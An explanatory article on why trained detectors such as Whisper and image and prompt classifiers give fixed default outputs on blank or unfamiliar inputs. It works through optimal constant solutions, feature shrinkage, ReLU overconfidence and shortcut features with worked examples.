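# Default outputs of learned detectors on empty and unfamiliar inputs, and what they show about shortcut features

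## Why a detector must answer when there is nothing to detect

OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper often outputs text when a recording contains no speech. The most common output is "thank you", which made up about a quarter of the invented transcripts that Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*.

A detector, in the broad sense, is a trained model that maps an input to a label, score, message or transcript describing what the input contains. Whisper, spam filters, programs that name the object in a photograph and classifiers that flag harmful text are all detectors. Developers train them mostly on inputs that contain something to detect, but in use they also receive pictures from a camera with its lens cap on, sound from an empty room, and blank messages. They still produce an output for each of these,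 often one of a few fixed values.

The values a detector outputs for an empty input carry information about the detector. They may come from constants the model learned in training, or from a superficial property of the empty input, such as darkness, that happened to go with one label in the training data. In the second case, the same property can also cause errors on ordinary inputs.

The input can even be missing altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro questions about pictures, but removed the pictures. On average, the models described the missing picture with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time.

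### From input to answer

A computer stores a photograph as numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A detector converts these into features, which are numbers that measure properties such as an edge, a texture or a shape. It then computes a score for each label. In the simplest case the scores are s = Wx + b, where x holds the features, W holds the weight of each feature for each label, and b holds one constant per label, called the bias term. Training adjusts W and b (and, in a neural network, the features themselves) until the right labels tend to score highest on the training examples.

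A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a computer vision lecture, works through a picture of a cat with scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and division turns them into probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly outputs "car". The division makes the three probabilities add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so even for a picture of a teapot, the classifier would have to divide the whole probability among cat, car and frog.

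Another example in the same lecture classifies a four-pixel picture as "cat", "dog" or "ship", with constants of 1.1, 3.2 and −1.2 added to the respective scores. In a black picture all four pixels are 0, so every product of a weight and a pixel is 0 and only the constants remain. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01, so the classifier labels the black picture "dog". The lecturers made these numbers up for teaching, and real systems usually rescale brightness so that zero lies near the average rather than at black. Even so, whenever the input contributes nothing to the scores, the constants determine the label.

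A detector with only two labels needs only one score, s. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−s) converts s into a probability. The detector assigns the first label if that probability reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5, and the second label otherwise, so every input receives one of the two.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls the premise of such designs the closed set assumption, under which a model for cats and dogs is built as if nothing else existed. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, attribute confident labels on meaningless images to this forced choice and propose an extra layer that estimates the probability of an unknown class. Designers can also make a detector abstain when its highest probability is low, but that helps only if empty inputs produce low probabilities, and the "dog" above would pass most such checks.

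A model can lack a way to answer "nothing" and still register that its input is empty. *To See or To Please* (2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. For each model, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, to separate blank pictures from real ones. At the best layer, the probe was right at least 99% of the time in every model, so a failure to register the blank does not explain the models' made-up answers about blank pictures. The probes do not show whether the models use that information when they answer.

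Whisper has no fixed list of labels, but a version of the same constraint applies to it. It writes its transcript in small pieces of text called tokens, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) notes that "Silence is not a token it can emit." When there is silence, Whisper can only stop writing. It does have a partial "nothing here" option, because it separately estimates how likely it is that a recording contains no speech, and the software around it can compare that estimate with a threshold. Some widely used software leaves this step out.

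### Empty inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A no-signal input, such as a black image, silence or an empty string, lacks what the detector is built to read. In speech recognition, errors on such inputs are easy to count because, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) points out, the correct transcript is empty and any text is wrong. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has no correct answer available, so an experimenter can only record which label it outputs and with what probability.

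An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the detector's training data. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on uncertainty, some researchers count only inputs from entirely new classes, while others include changes of style or context. The broader definition suits deployed detectors because they often receive familiar things in unfamiliar forms.

Empty and unfamiliar inputs overlap but are not the same. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model that learned to recognise dogs from photographs and then receives drawings of dogs. The drawings are out-of-distribution, yet each one contains a dog and has a right answer. Conversely, some developers now add recordings without speech to a speech recogniser's training data, so for their models silence is familiar even though it contains nothing to transcribe. A wrong label on a drawn dog means that the model failed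 to recognise something that was there, but a label on a black frame needs another explanation because the frame contains no dog.

Whether an input is empty also depends partly on the model. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of methods for explaining image classifiers, argues that a black or grey patch, which people tend to see as a gap in a picture, contains information for a neural network because its effect depends on the pictures the network learned from. An input with "no signal" therefore lacks only the intended kind of signal, and may still affect the model's features.

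A default output is one that a detector gives to a large share of no-signal or out-of-distribution inputs. Not every detector has one. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports that when image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were given microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, their answers were spread across many unrelated labels.

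Output concentration is the degree to which a detector gives the same few outputs to many inputs. The simplest measure is the share of inputs that receive the most common output. Another is the entropy of the output distribution, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of inputs that receive each output. If a thousand empty pictures all receive the same label, the entropy is 0 bits, and if they spread evenly over ten labels, it is 3.32 bits. Papers also report the entropy of the probabilities that a detector assigns to a single input, which measures how evenly the detector spreads probability across the labels. This entropy can be high even when every input receives the same label, as when a detector gives every black picture the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the same three labels.

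*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A shortcut feature is the property such a rule relies on, which predicts the label in the training data without determining it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) makes this precise by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. In the paper's illustration, a model that relies on the irrelevant feature gets every training point right and every test point wrong, while a model that relies on the relevant one misses two training points and no test points, so choosing by training accuracy alone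 would select the worse model.

### An invented example: owl or gull

Suppose that a detector must tell owls from gulls, and that its owl photographs all date from the night while most of its gull photographs date from the day. The detector, invented for illustration, has two features, each running from 0 to 1, and one score:

score = −0.5 + 4 × (owl shape) + 3 × (darkness)

The logistic function turns the score into the probability of "owl", and the threshold is 0.5. The detector learned a weight for darkness because darkness helped it classify training images, such as those of owls half hidden by a branch.

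| Picture | Owl shape | Darkness | Score | Probability of "owl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl at night | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.998 |
| Owl by day | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Gull by day | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Gull at night | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Grey frame | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Black frame | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

Neither frame contains a bird. The detector labels the grey frame "gull" because both features are zero, which leaves only the constant −0.5 in the score. It labels the black frame "owl", with much more confidence, because darkness adds 3 to the score. The black frame's label is evidence of a real defect, since a gull at night gets the same 0.92, but the grey frame's label gives no information about how darkness affects the score.

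The two frames also need different remedies. For the grey frame, an engineer could add a "no bird" label and train on empty frames, or accept the middling output of 0.38. For the black frame, the direct remedy is to train on photographs of owls by day and gulls at night, so that darkness stops predicting the label and its weight shrinks towards zero. The output for the black frame would then fall to 0.38 as well.

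Lowering the constant is a poor substitute. A constant of −3.5 would reduce the black frame's score to 0.38, but it would also reduce the score for the owl by day from 0.97 to 0.62, and the detector would still rely on darkness.

### Four explanations of a default output

A default output may be a fallback that doesn't depend on the input. In that case, the input's contribution fades on its way through the network and the bias terms determine the output, as with the grey frame. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a "backup default output", which is often close to the optimal constant solution, the best single answer for a model that ignores its input. If this explanation holds, black, white, grey and noisy pictures should all give the same output, and it should match what the bias terms produce alone. *Teaching Vision-Language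 Models to Decline* (2026) compares such pictures. One model answered questions about a black picture 72.6% of the time, a white one 73.2%, noise 73.6% and grey 74.6%, differences well within the statistical error. The kind of picture hardly affected whether that model answered, but these rates don't show which answers it gave.

The cause may instead be an active superficial cue, as with the black frame. If so, the output should change with the colour, pattern or texture of the input, even though every version is equally empty. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of photographs and found that a standard classifier's labels drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The first two do look like a pattern of black squares. Kang and colleagues found a close counterpart to the owl detector in a network that estimates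 age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant answer, but scattering noisy pixels over them raised the estimated age. They guess that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

A leftover class, also known as a sink class, receives every input that the detector does not recognise as belonging to the other class. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) describes a detector of AI-made images that relied on the traces of one family of image generators and labelled nearly everything else "real". A leftover class is easy to confuse with a fallback, as the owl detector shows. It has no feature for gulls, so "gull" just means "not an owl", and the grey frame gets the same score as a gull by day, 0.38. If we add a third feature, gull shape, with a weight of −4, the gull by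 day drops to 0.01 while the grey frame stays at 0.38. A detector with a leftover class should therefore give empty or unfamiliar inputs the same answer as genuine members of that class, with the same confidence, whereas one with a fallback should usually be visibly less confident about them. A leftover class should also include pictures full of detail if they lack the one trace that the detector relies on.

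Under confident extrapolation, an unfamiliar input pushes some feature far beyond the range that training covered, and the score changes with it. The simplest reason, given in Johnson's (2022) lecture slides on linear classifiers, is that multiplying the input by a number multiplies every score by that number, ignoring the bias term. A strange pattern that raised "owl shape" to 3 would give the invented detector a score of 11.5 and a probability of 0.99999. Neural networks are not linear, but they can behave similarly. Kang and colleagues found that digit images altered to fool a classifier moved its outputs away from the constant answer, and Valdenegro-Toro shows a classifier of handwritten digits that assigns very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing. If this explanation is right, confidence should rise as inputs move further from the training data, whereas under a fallback it should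 fall towards the confidence of the constant answer. Under confident extrapolation, the label should also vary with the kind of unfamiliar input, so a single default output should appear only when the test inputs all push the features in the same direction.

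## Theory: where the output goes when the input carries no usable signal

A fallback requires some fixed answer to fall back on. The usual candidate is the optimal constant solution, which Kang and colleagues define as

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and L is the loss, the penalty that training reduces. f* is the single output with the lowest average loss. The inputs do not appear in the formula, so f* depends only on the labels and the choice of loss.

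Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln q when the model gives probability q to the correct label. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training prompts are harmful and a model outputs the same harm probability q for all of them. Its average loss is −0.1 ln q − 0.9 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest at q = 0.1, where its slope, −0.1/q + 0.9/(1 − q), is zero. The loss there is 0.33, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5. With any number of labels, a model that gives the same output for every prompt minimizes its loss by giving each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training set.

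For the squared-error loss, (y − f)², the derivative of the total loss with respect to f is −2 Σ(yᵢ − f), which is zero when f is the average label. Given no usable signal, a network that estimates age from photographs would therefore output the average age in its training set. Some networks also output a spread, and these are usually trained with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which penalises misplaced certainty as well as error. Their best constant output is the average label with the spread of all the labels.

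Networks appear to learn to output the label average before they learn anything about the inputs. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row, under a symmetry condition on the data. A bias term acts like an input feature that equals 1 in every example. Because every example affects it, it changes faster than the weights on features that only some examples share. Image classifiers learning handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Early in training, their outputs approached the label average whatever the image showed, and only later differed between images.

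A network can also learn the label average without bias terms. Rubruck and colleagues trained image networks that had none, and the outputs still moved to the label average when the training pictures were ordinary digits. This did not happen when each class occupied its own part of a larger picture, so that the classes shared no pixels. In the linear case, this part of the output is proportional to ȳ(x̄·x), where ȳ is the average label, x̄ the average training input and x the current input, so it is zero when the input is all zeros. A network can therefore have learned the label average and still output something else for a picture of zeros.

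### Why unfamiliar inputs lose their influence

A network layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W, adds bias terms b and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, which gives σ(Wφ + b). σ is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The input affects the output only through Wφ. According to Kang and colleagues, Wφ shrinks as inputs become less familiar, until the bias terms determine the output.

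A layer may have hundreds of features, but the feature vectors of training inputs mostly point in a few directions, and training shapes the layer's weights W to amplify these directions and little else. For example, a layer might multiply one feature by 2 and another by 0.1. A training input with features (1, 0) and an unfamiliar input with features (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, but the layer's outputs have lengths 2 and about 1.2. This effect can compound across layers. If an unfamiliar input keeps only 60% as much length as a training input at each of four layers, it ends up with about 13% as much.

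Kang and colleagues checked these steps in a four-layer network for handwritten digits, using rotated digits as the unfamiliar inputs, and in a larger network for small photographs, using noisy ones. In the later layers, the length of Wφ fell as rotation or noise increased, and the fall grew from layer to layer. The share of the features along the most amplified directions also fell. The researchers then set the features near the end of each network to zero and computed the output from the remaining layers' constants alone. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution in both a cross-entropy model and a squared-error model. A network trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern on sketches and artistic renditions.

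In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) dispute the claim that unfamiliar pictures generally have shorter features. They found that feature length varies widely even among ordinary photographs in several modern ImageNet classifiers. Black and single-colour pictures do often produce small activations and short final features in these models, so the shrinking-feature mechanism may fit blank inputs better than unfamiliar ones. The Mahalanobis distance, a common test for unfamiliar inputs, measures how far an input's features lie from the typical features of each class. In the affected models, it gives inputs with short features a normal-looking score, so it often fails to flag a black picture.

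### What the mathematics establishes

Kang and colleagues also derived the mechanism for a simplified network with two labels, +1 and −1, and inputs of length at most 1. The network is

f(W; x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} … σ(W₁x))

where L is the number of layers and σ is the ReLU. It has no bias terms, and multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant, a property that mathematicians call homogeneity. Training minimises the exponential loss, exp(−y f(x)), by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

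Under these assumptions, a network whose loss approaches zero tends towards a solution to the problem of finding the smallest weights for which the margin, y f(x), is at least 1 on every training example. The margin is positive when the network is right and large when it is clearly right. Weights this small have no component in directions that are not needed to fit the training data. In a deep and wide enough network, each weight matrix is then close to rank one, which means it passes on essentially a single direction.

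Training inputs must have long features in such a network. If every training example has a margin of at least γ, the outputs have at least that size. Each layer can lengthen its input only by a limited factor. If C₀ is the limit for all the layers combined, then the average feature length for inputs like those in training is at least about γ/C₀, less an error that shrinks as the training set grows.

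For unfamiliar inputs there is an upper bound. Each layer j has a projection Aⱼ onto one direction. If, at any layer, the part of the features along that direction has an average length of at most ε, then

E|f(x)| ≲ C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L+1)/L))

where E is the average over unfamiliar inputs and C₂ is another constant. In this form the bound is weak. As the number of layers grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, which is as large as the margin on the training examples, so the bound allows outputs of ordinary size. An intermediate step in the proof is tighter. It contains the factor √(C^(2/L)(L+1)/L − 1), with C a constant, which does go to zero with depth. Carrying that factor through would leave a bound of about C₀ε.

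The proof assumes that training finds the best solution of the margin problem, but gradient flow guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. The theorem also applies only to inputs whose features have no component along the amplified direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is true of a black picture or a strange prompt.

To study the fallback value itself, Kang and colleagues added one constant b to the network's output. If the weights and the constant converge in direction, then

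b ∝ Σ yₖ, summed over the margin points

The margin points are the training examples with the smallest margin, which the network only just gets right. Under the exponential loss, every other example has a negligible effect late in training, so only the labels of the margin points influence the constant. If seven of ten margin points have the label +1 and three have −1, their labels sum to 4 and the constant is positive.

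The constant matches the optimal constant solution if the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, but the proof does not guarantee that they do. In a set where 10% of prompts are harmful, half of the margin points could be harmful. The sum would then be zero, and the fallback would favor neither label instead of favoring "harmless".

### Tests on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues tested the broader claim on models trained on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews and images of objects, animals, skin lesions and faces. The unfamiliar inputs differed from the training data in blur, noise, artistic style, subspecies, product subtype, patients' country or reviewer. Across the datasets, the researchers trained the models with cross-entropy, squared error and Gaussian losses.

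They scored the unfamiliarity of each test set by training a simple classifier to tell its inputs from training inputs, then averaging the probability the classifier gave to the correct source. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. For two of the losses, they measured the distance between the model's predictions and the constant answer with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the model's distribution p equals the constant distribution q. For squared error, they used the average squared difference. Under all three losses, predictions moved towards the constant answer as the unfamiliarity score rose.

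In the Gaussian models, the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, towards the wide spread of the constant answer. This helps to exclude the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs just make every output number smaller, because then the predicted spread would have shrunk too.

This evidence has weaknesses. The unfamiliarity score measures how easily a classifier can separate two sets, so a test set made up of one distinctive kind of training picture would score high even though the model was trained on such pictures. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average prediction towards the label frequencies. The test inputs were all altered or unusual examples of real things, and none of the eight datasets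 included black frames or empty text.

The claim also failed for digits altered to fool a classifier (adversarial inputs) and for the faces with noisy pixels. The altered digits had longer features than ordinary ones throughout the network, perhaps because the changes pushed them towards directions the weights amplify. In one inner layer of the age estimator, feature length rose with pixel noise and fell with blur. In both cases, feature length was a better guide than unfamiliarity to whether the output would approach the constant answer.

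### A proof that confidence can grow without limit

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that if a classifier is built from linear layers and ReLUs, then for almost every input x, the probability of one of the labels tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a larger and larger number α. This result seems incompatible with a fallback output.

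The proof uses the fact that a ReLU is linear on either side of zero. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its scores follow a linear formula, Vx + a. Because the regions are convex, a straight line from zero through x crosses only finitely many boundaries, and after the last crossing it stays in one region. In that region, the score of label k at the point αx is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the row of V for that label. As α increases, the gap between the label with the largest vₖ·x and the others grows linearly, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no region's V has two identical rows, since the gap between those two labels' scores would not grow with α.

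Suppose there are two labels and the gap between their scores is 0.1α − 1. At α = 1 the gap is −0.9 and the first label has a probability of 0.29. At α = 100 the gap is 9 and its probability is 0.9999. The constant −1 determines the label for small inputs but has little effect for large ones, so it does not act as a fallback when the input is large.

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. They measured how four ordinarily trained classifiers behave in practice. The table gives each classifier's average probability for its top label on three kinds of picture, and the factor by which they typically had to brighten random noise before the classifier reached 99.9% confidence.

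| Training data | Real test images | Smoothed noise | Noise altered to raise confidence | Median factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 |

All four classifiers were less confident about smoothed noise than about real images, as a fallback predicts, but their outputs were still far from the constant answer. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so the constant answer has a confidence of 0.10, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier's average was 0.825. When Hein and colleagues clipped the brightened noise back to the permitted pixel range, each classifier still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the pictures.

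### When each result applies

The two theorems are compatible because their assumptions do not overlap. Kang and colleagues assume inputs of limited length whose features miss the amplified direction, while Hein and colleagues scale the input up without limit. Their theorem does not apply to an all-zero input (a black or mid-grey picture, depending on how the system scales brightness), because it stays all zero when multiplied by any number.

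This does not determine which behaviour a particular detector will show. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) name three conditions that favour convergence to a constant: bounded outputs, normalisation inside the network, and inputs with many dimensions. They expect outputs to grow without limit in networks that estimate a quantity from a few numbers, without normalisation.

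Bounded outputs explain less than the other two. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, whereas an estimated price has no upper limit. But a probability of 1 still expresses complete certainty, and Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns bounded outputs of this kind.

One of Rocha and colleagues' own experiments shows that a bounded output need not approach the label average either. They trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The output of a network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The average label is 3 for inputs spread evenly over the training range.

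Most current networks use units that do not level off. With ReLU units, the output continued in a straight line beyond the data. With GELU units, which are a smooth relative of the ReLU and common in language models, the output grew without limit in both directions in 14 of 15 networks. In the other network, every unit switched off on one side of the data, and the output fell back to the bias term.

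Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a layer's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation, so doubling all of them doesn't change the result. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence. They proved that without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit, and that using it once anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a fixed bound for every input.

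They also tested ordinary networks on proteins larger than any in the training data. Networks with layer normalisation predicted a structural property of these proteins with an R² of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for networks without it. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

Bounded scores can still be large, though, and a gap of 9 between two scores means 99.99% confidence. A fallback also does not depend on normalisation. Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in a similar way in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which uses statistics from many examples at once) and with neither.

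The number of dimensions seems to matter most. A picture has thousands of pixels, and training uses only a few of the directions its features could point in, so much of an unfamiliar picture is likely to lie outside them. A single-number input can differ from the training data only by being larger or smaller. Ziomek and colleagues add that high-dimensional inputs tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another, so training sets that cause unlimited growth are very unlikely. This applies to typical inputs, but a deliberate search can still find the amplified directions, as the altered noise in the table shows.

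Some designs have a guaranteed default output. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that are centred on training examples and shrink toward zero with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that far from the data such a network gives each of K labels a probability close to 1/K. This matches the optimal constant solution only if the labels were equally common in training.

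A designer can also add a fallback to an existing model. In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) argue that the training data cannot in general determine how a model behaves far from that data. They compute the final prediction as T × (model's prediction) + (1 − T) × (chosen fallback), where T falls towards zero as the measured distance from the training data grows.

### How a cautious probability becomes one fixed label

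If an input has no influence on a prompt classifier, the classifier outputs a constant harm probability. This probability is 0.10 if 10% of the training prompts were harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier passes every such input, including the harmful ones. A probability of 0.10 corresponds to a log-odds score of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2, so an input that still has some influence must raise the score by 2.2 to change the label, and a shift of a few tenths is not enough. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would make the classifier block all of these inputs, but it still could not distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones.

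Developers often balance the classes so that the rare one carries enough weight in training. The constant answer is then a probability of 0.50, which corresponds to a score of 0, so even a slight remaining influence determines the label. If every garbled prompt in a test adds 0.05 to the score, each gets a probability of 0.51 and the label "harmful". If every blank prompt subtracts 0.05, each gets 0.49 and passes. Someone who saw only the labels would conclude that the classifier reacts strongly, and in opposite ways, to garbled and blank prompts, although the probabilities differ by less than 0.03.

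With more than two labels, the same thing happens without a threshold. Suppose there are ten labels, and one makes up 11% of the training examples while the others make up 9.9% each. The constant answer gives every input the most common label with 11% confidence, so the outputs are completely concentrated on one label even though each prediction is almost as uncertain as it can be. With a different loss, the constant answer can be to abstain, as in an experiment by Kang and colleagues.

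### Why darkness or format should matter

According to the theory, each network has a single fallback output, so blank pictures of every colour should get nearly the same probability. If that output is close to the threshold, the input's small remaining influence can be enough to give two kinds of blank picture different labels. That influence is too small to explain the difference between the black and grey frames in the owl example, or the jump in a text classifier's harm probability when someone adds a heading or a pair of brackets to an empty message.

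For language models, the relevant average may not cover the whole training set. According to *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), a model's made-up answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its finetuning data (the data used in a later round of training). If unreadable text resembles one small group of training examples, that group's labels could affect the output more than the overall label frequencies do.

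Under Kang and colleagues' mechanism, a black frame can get a confident "owl" only if darkness lies along a direction that the weights amplify. The frame then has long features although it contains no bird, much as noisy pixels lengthened the features in the age estimator. But the theory takes the amplified directions as given. They are whatever helped separate the labels in training, and the theorems do not distinguish the shape of a wing from the darkness of the sky behind it. Whether the weights amplify darkness or format depends on how often each accompanied each label in the training data, which an experimenter can control.

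## Experiments that plant a superficial feature in the training data

When a detector labels a black frame "owl", researchers cannot tell from the label alone whether darkness went with owls in its training data. They can study such associations by planting one themselves. For example, they might tint most pictures of one class green, train a network on the full set, and then test it on pictures with the tint removed or swapped between classes. Only the tint has changed, so any loss of accuracy comes from the network's reliance on it. They can also train a second network on the untinted pictures to check that the intended feature was learnable.

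### What counts as a shortcut

Tanaka and colleagues write their distinction between core and spurious features as two conditions on the label y:

training: not (z_spurious ⊥ y | z_core)

deployment: z_spurious ⊥ y | z_core

Here ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Because the second condition concerns deployment, whether a feature is spurious depends on where people use the detector. For example, a lake in the background may be a useful feature for a duck detector used on a lake but a spurious one for a detector used in a farmyard.

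Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tie their definition to a trained model instead. A core feature is one that two inputs share exactly when they share a label. To compare two features, Li and colleagues take pairs of inputs that differ in feature k but agree in the other one, and compute

S_k = average of (same output) − (same label)

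where each bracket is 1 if it holds for the pair and 0 if it does not. Darkness is a shortcut relative to shape if S_darkness is lower than S_shape, and half the difference is the shortcut bias, which runs from 0 to 1.

The invented owl detector outputs "gull" for the gull by day and "owl" for the other three birds. Two pairs differ only in darkness. The two owls have the same output and the same label, which gives 0, and the two gulls have the same label but different outputs, which gives −1, so S_darkness is −0.5. Two pairs differ only in shape. The night pair has the same output but different labels, which gives 1, and the day pair has different outputs and different labels, which gives 0, so S_shape is 0.5. The shortcut bias is 0.5.

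Li and colleagues also prove that if a task has a core feature, any model that is right sometimes but not always has some shortcut feature relative to that core feature. This result is little cause for concern, because the model's own output usually qualifies as such a shortcut. The bias is informative only for a feature named in advance, such as darkness.

Other definitions are in use. Li and colleagues list three: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt. The lake behind the duck fits the second definition even if every future duck is on a lake. "Feature" has no agreed general definition either. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that this is why researchers use partly artificial datasets,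 where a feature is easier to define.

### How an easy feature holds back a harder one

The logistic loss on one training example is ln(1 + e^−m), where the margin m is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Suppose the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is colour and x₂ is shape. In one class colour is 2 and shape is 0.5, and in the other they are −2 and −0.5. Either feature alone determines the label, but colour is easier to learn because its values are larger.

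Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent increases w₁ at the rate 2/(1 + e^m) and w₂ at the rate 0.5/(1 + e^m). The shared factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks as the margin m grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.0067 at a margin of 5, where learning has almost stopped. By then w₁ is 2.35 and w₂ is 0.59, so colour supplies 4.71 of the margin and shape only 0.29. Without colour, w₂ would have had to reach 10 for the same margin. Shape was just as predictive with or without colour, but colour reduced the loss first and left little gradient for shape.

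This model gives a correctly shaped grey picture a probability of only 0.57 for the right class. If the picture has the wrong colour, the probability falls to 0.01. The model gives a blank picture in the first class's colour a probability of 0.99 for that class.

The effect is weaker if some training pictures have the wrong colour. Their margins become negative as w₁ grows, so their gradient stays large and keeps increasing the weight on shape.

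*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for the case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a general definition. If sᵢ is the strength of feature i in the training data and zⱼ* is the fully trained network's response to feature j, then feature i starves feature j when

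dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Strengthening one feature weakens the network's response to the other. They proved this for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

Their main experiment used handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could reach 75% accuracy at best. Each digit was red or green, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way got 23.7% of the test pictures right, while one trained on grey digits got 73.0%.

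Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the network on pictures that had the colour but no digit. It was right 9.4% of the time, close to the 10% that a rule based on colour alone would achieve, and the entropy of its output probabilities was 0.00, which means it was completely confident. This result is like the black frame in the owl example, except that here the researchers know which coincidence in the training data caused the answer.

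A second network was trained with a penalty on large scores, which stops the easy feature from using up the gradient. It got 68.4% of the reversed-colour digits right, although the researchers tuned the penalty on test pictures. It also scored 9.4% on the coloured blanks, but with less confidence than the first network. It had learned the colour rule, but shape usually outweighed colour when a digit was present. A detector's output on an empty input can therefore reveal a feature that it has learned but that causes few errors on real inputs.

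### Simplicity bias

In the coloured digits, colour matched the training labels more often than shape did, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it. The experiment therefore does not show that networks prefer colour because it is easy. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, separated the effect of a feature's simplicity from the effect of how well it predicts the label. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it.

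In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, one feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separates the classes. Each of the other features places the classes in five alternating bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Every feature determines the label by itself. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling breaks the feature's link with the label but keeps its values within their usual range, whereas blacking out part of an input adds an unfamiliar value.

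Shuffling the simple number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded numbers at once changed almost nothing, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple number. Networks trained without the simple number reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the bands.

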